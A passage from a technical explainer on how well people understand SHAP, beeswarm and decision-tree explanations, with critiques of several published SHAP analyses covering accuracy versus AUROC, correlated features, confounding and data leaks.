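*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations of heart-disease predictions. The researchers recruited 50 people online and analysed the answers of 49, most of them under 30. The predictions came from four small trees built with GOSDT, the exact tree-building algorithm from the fourth section.

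Participants read the explanations as text and did not see the trees. A local tree explanation gave the rule that applied to one patient, such as an unhealthy weight combined with heavy drinking. A global one listed every rule that leads to a high-risk prediction and identified the one that applied. The SHAP explanation, which everyone saw first, was also local and gave a bulleted list of the features that had raised one patient's predicted risk. The study therefore did not compare trees with beeswarm plots.

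Before and after each explanation, participants selected the features they thought influenced the prediction. The error in the table is the share of features they got wrong afterwards. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Explanation | Leaves in the tree | Rated completeness | Rated understandability | Rated wordiness | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP list, one patient | 6 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
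| One rule, easy | 6 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| One rule, hard | 9 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| All high-risk rules, easy | 6 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| All high-risk rules, hard | 10 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

Participants rated the full list of rules from the largest tree as the most understandable, but they made by far the most errors with it. The differences in ratings were not statistically significant, but the increases in error from easy to hard explanations were. Participants evidently did not notice that the harder explanations confused them more. Eleven participants favoured local explanations, while the other 38 tended to rate global ones higher.

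The hard explanations were difficult because of surprising conditions as well as tree size, such as a high risk "even if" the patient's weight was healthy. About half or more of the participants left out the features that came after "even if". Many errors overall came from confusing one cholesterol measurement with another. Better wording might therefore prevent some errors without making the tree smaller.

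The comparison between local and global explanations is less reliable. The researchers asked which features influenced the prediction for a particular patient, but for a global explanation they counted every feature in the tree as correct. Someone who sensibly selected only the features in that patient's rule would have scored badly. The error was slightly higher with SHAP than with the single rule from the same tree, but the difference was not significant, and participants had not yet had any practice.

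People rated understandability by saying whether they knew how the model would behave for another patient. The study did not include a forward simulation test, which could have checked this directly by giving them another patient and asking them to predict the model's output.

### When part of the explanation is wrong

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used forward simulation and controlled how accurate the explanations were. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data from 200 participants. Each participant saw line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained an added peak or an added valley. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the explanation, a coloured band, to find the right stretch.

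In one group the band covered exactly the right stretch. In the other three, the researchers moved it sideways so that it overlapped the right stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 charts, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answer for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who described the rule correctly |
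|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data are compatible with no loss and with a loss of almost 15 percentage points. Going from 70% to 55% made little difference, probably because most people were already close to guessing at 70%.

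Even a perfect explanation helped only some participants. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many others stayed near chance. Of those 23, 12 could describe the rule, nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Predicting a model's answers well is therefore good evidence that someone has learned something about the model, but not that they can explain it.

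Participants' confidence fell much less than their accuracy. With perfect explanations (100% overlap), 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55% overlap, that share was still 37%, although their predictions were barely better than guesses. Ratings of understanding were related to accuracy only in the 100% group, and the relationship was weak to moderate. Readers who can't check an explanation's accuracy therefore can't rely on feeling that they understand the model.

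These percentages are not thresholds for SHAP or surrogate trees. An 85% overlap is not the same measure as a surrogate's 85% agreement with its model, and the study used artificial data with no real model. Every group had an explanation, so the results do not show whether a badly placed band is worse than no band.

### Tests of the beeswarm plot itself

Few studies test how well people read beeswarm plots. The study by Okeson and colleagues comes closest, but it did not compare participants who had a beeswarm plot with participants who did not. Studies of SHAP charts more often use charts of a single prediction, which have no colour scale for feature values and no piles of dots.

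*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, analysed answers from 546 people in two experiments. Participants used SHAP charts of predicted house prices to say which features mattered most, whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and what effect several features had together. They answered the first kind of question correctly most often. Plain bar charts worked as well as waterfall plots, which place the bars end to end to show that they add up to the prediction. Force plots, in which the contributions that raise and lower the prediction meet from opposite sides, did worse in the first experiment.

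In this study, people who found a chart more informative also tended to score higher. Participants who reported knowing more about AI also found the charts more informative, yet they scored slightly lower. If readers have trouble with the direction of an effect on a bar chart, they may also have trouble on a beeswarm, where they have to combine position with colour, but confirming this would require a direct test.

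Clinicians' opinions of SHAP charts are mostly favourable. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiologists and other cardiovascular staff praised the bars and colours for giving a quick overview, and many said that the explanations matched their clinical experience. Several found the axis labels unclear until someone explained them. These responses are evidence of preference, but a match with experience does not show that a reader has understood the model. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* included beeswarm plots, and waterfall plots for individual patients, in a usability study of a lung-cancer tool.

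Trust is also a poor proxy for understanding. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues compared six kinds of explanation of biased models, including SHAP waterfall and force plots but no beeswarm plots, and found that comprehension and trust were inversely related. An explanation that lowers trust in an unfair model may be working as it should.

A useful test of the beeswarm would have to distinguish information missing from the plot from information that readers overlook. Chen, Johnson and colleagues do this by training a program on the participants' task, with the same explanations, and using its accuracy to measure how much useful information the explanations contain. In their experiments, when the program was much more accurate with one explanation than another, people showed a similar difference. No program could tell the exclusive-or model from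 its opposite using a beeswarm, because the two plots are identical, so training readers would not help. The outliers in the census model were visible in the plot, so a clearer display or better training might have been enough for readers to notice them.

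## What published analyses show about reading these plots

Researchers who publish SHAP rankings usually built the models themselves, but can still misread the results. Several recent analyses of AI systems and online text give enough detail to compare the researchers' conclusions with what their models learned.

### A classifier that barely beats guessing

*The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of an arithmetic expression is preserved when it is put into words. One language model, the generator, turns the expression into a word problem, and another, the extractor, tries to recover the expression from the text alone. Among the 12 models with public weights, only 9.4% of attempts succeeded on average. To find out why, the researchers trained 200 gradient-boosted trees to predict success and reported each feature's share of the total mean absolute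 SHAP value.

| Feature | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Size of the generator | 39.1% |
| Proportion of arithmetic words in the problem | 19.5% |
| Size of the extractor | 17.9% |
| Depth of the expression's nesting | 9.2% |
| Number of operators | 7.8% |
| How far the nesting branches to the right | 4.6% |
| Whether both models belong to the same family | 1.9% |

The classifier predicts 88.1% of held-out attempts correctly, while always predicting failure would be correct for 87.8%. A gain of three correct predictions per thousand suggests there is hardly anything to explain.

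However, accuracy is a poor check when one outcome is rare. Suppose 1,000 attempts fall into two equal groups, with a success rate of 22% in one and 2% in the other. A model that estimates both rates exactly still predicts failure every time, because failure is more likely in both groups. Its accuracy is 88%, the same as predicting failure every time without using the groups. Yet its AUROC, the ranking measure from the first section, is 0.74 (counting ties as half). The classifier of Suau and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.812, so it has learned a good deal about which attempts are more likely to succeed.

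Suau and colleagues defend the classifier by saying that its value lies in the SHAP decomposition, not in its raw accuracy. That would not be enough on its own, because the shares add up to 100% for any model, including one that has learned only noise. The AUROC is a better defence, but it measures only the order of the predictions, and SHAP values also depend on the size of the predictions. An analyst who wants to interpret the size of an effect should therefore also compare predicted with observed success rates. Zhou and colleagues did this for their random forests and found a close match.

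A model may predict well only on the kind of data it learned from. De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, trained random forests to estimate depression scores from text that language models had written while playing invented people. They then tested the forests on transcribed speech from 63 patients with depression and 52 other people. The best accuracy was 68%, compared with 55% for always guessing depression. Their beeswarm plots describe how the forests score machine-written text, and the modest accuracy on real speech is a reason for caution in applying those patterns to patients.

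### A feature that stands in for another

Suau and colleagues conclude that the structure of the expression, not model family, governs failure. Their SHAP shares support neither claim. The sizes of the two models account for 57% of the attribution, and the three structural features account for 21.6%. The classifier's inputs also included only whether the two models belonged to the same family, not which family each belonged to. The small share for that feature suggests that models do not understand members of their own family better than they understand other models, but it does not show whether some families are better than others.

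The model families differ greatly. Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 are similar in size, but extractors recovered 3.3%, 20.5% and 25.8%, respectively, of the expressions they put into words. A tree can capture some of these differences through the size feature because few of the 12 models have the same size. For example, Gemma-3-12B is the only one between 8 and 14 billion weights, so two splits on size can isolate it. Some of the 39.1% attributed to generator size therefore probably reflects which model was used, and a reader who attributes all of it to size will overestimate the benefit of a larger model.

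### Equally accurate models that use different features

In *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained classifiers to detect peer reviews written by language models. They collected 5,772 human reviews and 2,000 machine-written ones, and had the language model Claude rate each review from 0 to 1 on eight markers, such as repetition and the absence of personal remarks. A random forest and two gradient-boosting programs, XGBoost and LightGBM, each misclassified nine of the 2,332 test reviews.

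One of their charts compares each marker's importance across the models, with the top marker in each set to 1. Linguistic homogeneity (uniform sentences and tone) scores 0.03 in XGBoost, 0.67 in the random forest and 0.93 in LightGBM. The marker's importance appears to differ greatly among three equally accurate models.

But these appear to be the importance scores built into each program; they are not SHAP values. XGBoost's score reflects how much a feature's splits improve the fit, while LightGBM by default counts how many splits use the feature. Dividing the published mean absolute SHAP values by the largest in each model gives a very different comparison.

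| Importance of linguistic homogeneity, relative to the top marker | XGBoost | Random forest | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published comparison chart | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The marker ranks second by SHAP in all three models, behind the absence of personal remarks. Most of the apparent disagreement came from comparing different measures. The paper's abstract also mixes up these measures when it says that both feature importance and SHAP identify repetition as one of the two dominant predictors. XGBoost's built-in score ranks repetition second, but SHAP does not.

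The models still disagree on some features further down the ranking. Standardized structure, such as labelled lists of strengths and weaknesses, ranks third by SHAP in the random forest but near the bottom in XGBoost. Different verdicts on the reviews are unlikely to explain this, because each model makes only nine errors, so any two must agree on at least 2,314 of the 2,332 reviews.

Correlation between the markers is a more likely reason. Standardized structure and repetition have a correlation of 0.83, so a model can often use either one. A random forest considers only a random subset of the features at each split, so it can split on structure when repetition is not in the subset. Boosting that considers every feature can keep splitting on whichever marker is slightly better. The resulting models give nearly the same predictions on real reviews, where the two markers usually rise and fall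 together, but would give different predictions for a review with only one of them.

Less accurate models can differ even more. Suppose two markers each classify 90% of reviews correctly but fail on different ones. A model that uses only the first marker is as accurate as a model that uses only the second, although the models disagree about 20% of the reviews. In an interventional beeswarm plot of either model, all the dots for the unused marker would be at zero. A reader of one plot could correctly conclude that the model doesn't use that marker, but not that the marker is useless for detecting machine-written reviews.

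An analyst therefore needs more than one good model to support a finding about the data. Even a single algorithm can produce several feature rankings, as it did for the 100 credit models described earlier, which differed only in their random seeds. An analyst who compares rankings across models also has to use the same importance measure and output scale for all of them.

### A direction that fits only half the cases

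Văduva and colleagues interpret their beeswarm plots as showing that high marker scores consistently push a prediction toward "machine" and low scores toward "human". The average scores in their data make this doubtful. Half of the machine-written reviews came from an ordinary prompt and half from a prompt that told the language models to disguise their style, for instance by adding personal remarks, and the models overdid the disguise.

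| Average marker score | Ordinary machine reviews | Human reviews | Disguised machine reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic homogeneity | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Absence of personal remarks | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

Human reviews are in the middle on both markers. The disguised reviews score at or below the human average on nearly all of the other markers too, but the tree ensembles still missed at most six of the 600 machine-written reviews in the test set. SHAP values add up to the prediction, so a disguised review that the model correctly flags must have some positive values. If all its scores are low, those positive values belong to low scores. So for many reviews, a very low score must move the prediction toward "machine-written".

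This pattern also explains how linguistic homogeneity can rank second even though its average is almost the same for machine-written reviews (0.55) as for human ones (0.52). The two kinds of machine review fall on opposite sides of the human average, so their differences from it cancel out when they are averaged together. Logistic regression, which has to give each marker a single direction of effect, wrongly flagged 211 human reviews, while the tree ensembles flagged three or four. A dependence plot for each marker, with the two kinds of machine review in different colours, would show whether the effect reverses at low scores.

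### Importance and the cost of removal

A model can perform almost as well after losing one of its most important features. In the forests of Zhou and colleagues, unguessability, or how hard the answer is to guess, was among the six most important of 19 features. Retraining without it and two others lowered the average AUROC from 0.839 to 0.827. For GPT-4o, it fell from 0.881 to 0.871.

The importance ranking in this case used permutation importance, not SHAP, so it isn't direct evidence about beeswarm plots. But the same thing can happen with SHAP. For example, suppose a yes-or-no feature U matches a balanced yes-or-no outcome in 90% of cases, and a second feature V matches U in 95% of cases, with its mismatches at random. Suppose also that a model uses only U and predicts a probability of 0.9 or 0.1.

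| Question about U | Answer |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.4 (V has 0) |
| Accuracy of the existing model after shuffling U | falls from 90% to 50% |
| Accuracy of a new model trained on V alone | 86% |

SHAP attributes all the importance to U, and the existing model is useless without it, but a new model trained without U performs only four percentage points worse. SHAP and shuffling both describe the existing model, while retraining allows the learning algorithm to find a substitute for the missing feature. An analyst can therefore determine whether to stop collecting a feature only by retraining without it.

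How much a model's performance drops when features are removed also depends on where the model will be used. Zhou and colleagues tested several smaller sets of features on questions like those used for training, on new kinds of task, and on new benchmarks (published collections of test questions).

| Features used | Similar questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six most important | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
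| All except unguessability and two others | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only unguessability and those two | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

The forests with 16 features did better than those with six on familiar questions, but slightly worse on new benchmarks. This may be because the larger set lacks unguessability, a feature that may carry over well to unfamiliar questions, or because some of the extra features led the forests to learn quirks of the original benchmarks. In either case, an analyst who tested removing features only on familiar questions would have chosen the weaker set for new ones.

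De Duro and colleagues divided their features into four families: social background, personality, emotions in the text, and the network of links between its words. Before computing any SHAP values, they trained nine forests on different families and combinations of families. Social background alone explained no meaningful variance in depression, anxiety or stress, but it helped predict life satisfaction. Comparing the forests shows how well a whole group of features predicts an outcome, which a beeswarm plot doesn't show because it gives each feature a separate row.

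For each beeswarm plot, De Duro and colleagues used the smallest set of features whose R² was within 0.01 of the best, and they displayed at most 15 rows. A feature with no row may therefore have been informative but replaceable by other features. Readers need the results for all nine forests to distinguish such a feature from one that carries no information.

### Association and cause

Suau and colleagues interpret the 19.5% share for arithmetic words as a sign that mathematical phrasing makes word problems easier to decode. This is a causal claim, and it could be false because of confounding, where a third factor affects both the feature and the outcome. For example, a skilled generator might use more arithmetic words and also describe the expression more clearly, even if the words themselves don't help.

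Suppose two generators of the same size each write half of the problems. The skilled one uses many arithmetic words in 80% of its problems, and the unskilled one does so in 20%. Extractors decode 30% of the skilled generator's problems and 5% of the unskilled one's, regardless of wording. Overall, they decode 25% of the problems with many arithmetic words and 10% of the others. A model given only the wording predicts these two rates, so its SHAP values are 0.075 for problems with many arithmetic words and −0.075 for the others. These values are correct for the model, but telling either generator to use more arithmetic words would not change how often extractors decode its problems.

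Suau and colleagues' classifier includes the generator's size, but models of similar size differed greatly in skill, so including size cannot remove this kind of confounding. A better test would be to have the same generator write each problem twice, once with many arithmetic words and once with few, and compare how often extractors succeed on the two versions.

The structural features in the same ranking are less open to this objection. Suau and colleagues generated the expressions at random and gave the same 2,450 to every pair of models, so a generator's skill could not affect how deeply an expression was nested. If success falls with depth, something about the deeper expressions must be responsible, although it may not be depth itself, because deeper expressions also tend to contain more operators. The SHAP ranking lists depth and arithmetic words together, so readers have to learn from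 the study's design that the researchers controlled the depth and the language models chose the words.

In *AraEngage*, Ibrahim, Dalloua and colleagues (2026) word their claims more carefully. They trained a random forest to predict engagement with 10,000 Arabic news posts on Facebook. The model explained 38% of the variance in held-out posts. They describe features as "associated with" engagement and write that SHAP values describe how the fitted model uses each feature, not causal effects.

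In Ibrahim and colleagues' analysis, long posts received the most reactions, comments and shares on average, but the SHAP values favoured short posts. The researchers point out that the averages use raw counts, while the model predicts engagement divided by the page's number of followers and also takes other features into account. They suggest that larger pages might publish longer posts. For example, a page with a million followers might get 1,000 reactions to each long post, and a page with 10,000 followers might get 100 to each short one. The long posts would then have ten times as many reactions but only a tenth as many per follower. The researchers also say that neither comparison shows that shortening a post would change its engagement.

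They also warn about the follower count, which is both a model feature and the number they divide reactions by to get the engagement score. If two pages get the same number of reactions, the one with fewer followers has the higher score. The model can use this arithmetic to make better predictions, so a high SHAP value for followers need not reflect anything about how readers behave.

### Faults behind the top and bottom rows

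Ibrahim and colleagues also show how a beeswarm plot can help find a fault. Their features included counts of commands (such as "share!"), hedging words and religious expressions, based on word lists. In the plot, commands and hedges had SHAP values close to zero, while religious expressions ranked first. The researchers checked what the three lists were counting rather than concluding that calls to action make no difference to engagement.

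All of the word lists had problems. Arabic text usually omits short vowels, so the command "express!" looks the same as the preposition "via", which appears 845 times in the posts. One of the hedging words means "may" before one verb form and "has indeed" before another, so the count mixed doubt with certainty. The religious list included Jerusalem and the Al-Aqsa mosque, which often appear in political news. So the plot's top row did not measure only religious language, and the rows near zero were not fair tests of commands and hedges.

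The plot showed which results needed an explanation, but it took people who knew the language to find these faults. Ibrahim and colleagues have not yet retrained the model with corrected lists, so commands and hedges may still matter little.

A data leak, in which information about the answer gets into the features, can be harder to notice because it looks like good performance. Văduva and colleagues found a likely leak while using Claude to rate the reviews. Their early prompt described Claude as an expert in detecting machine-written reviews, and Claude gave machine-written text marker scores of 0.85 to 0.95 and human text 0.10 to 0.20. The researchers suspected that Claude was recognising machine writing and scoring the markers to match, so they replaced the prompt with a neutral one. They noticed the problem in the scores themselves. A beeswarm plot of those scores would probably have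 looked excellent, with red dots on one side and blue dots on the other.

De Duro and colleagues avoided a leak by considering where each feature came from. They had assigned every invented person a level of mental health and told the language model to answer the questionnaire accordingly. They left this level out of the features because it was a rough version of the score the forests were trained to predict. If they had included it, it would probably have ranked first.

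High accuracy combined with one dominant row in the summary plot is a good reason to investigate where that feature came from. The final models of Văduva and colleagues had both, with 99.6% accuracy and the absence of personal remarks far ahead of most other markers. Their prompt for disguised reviews targeted the eight markers, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise the effects of two prompts. Testing them on machine-written reviews from other people's prompts would show how much of the accuracy remains.
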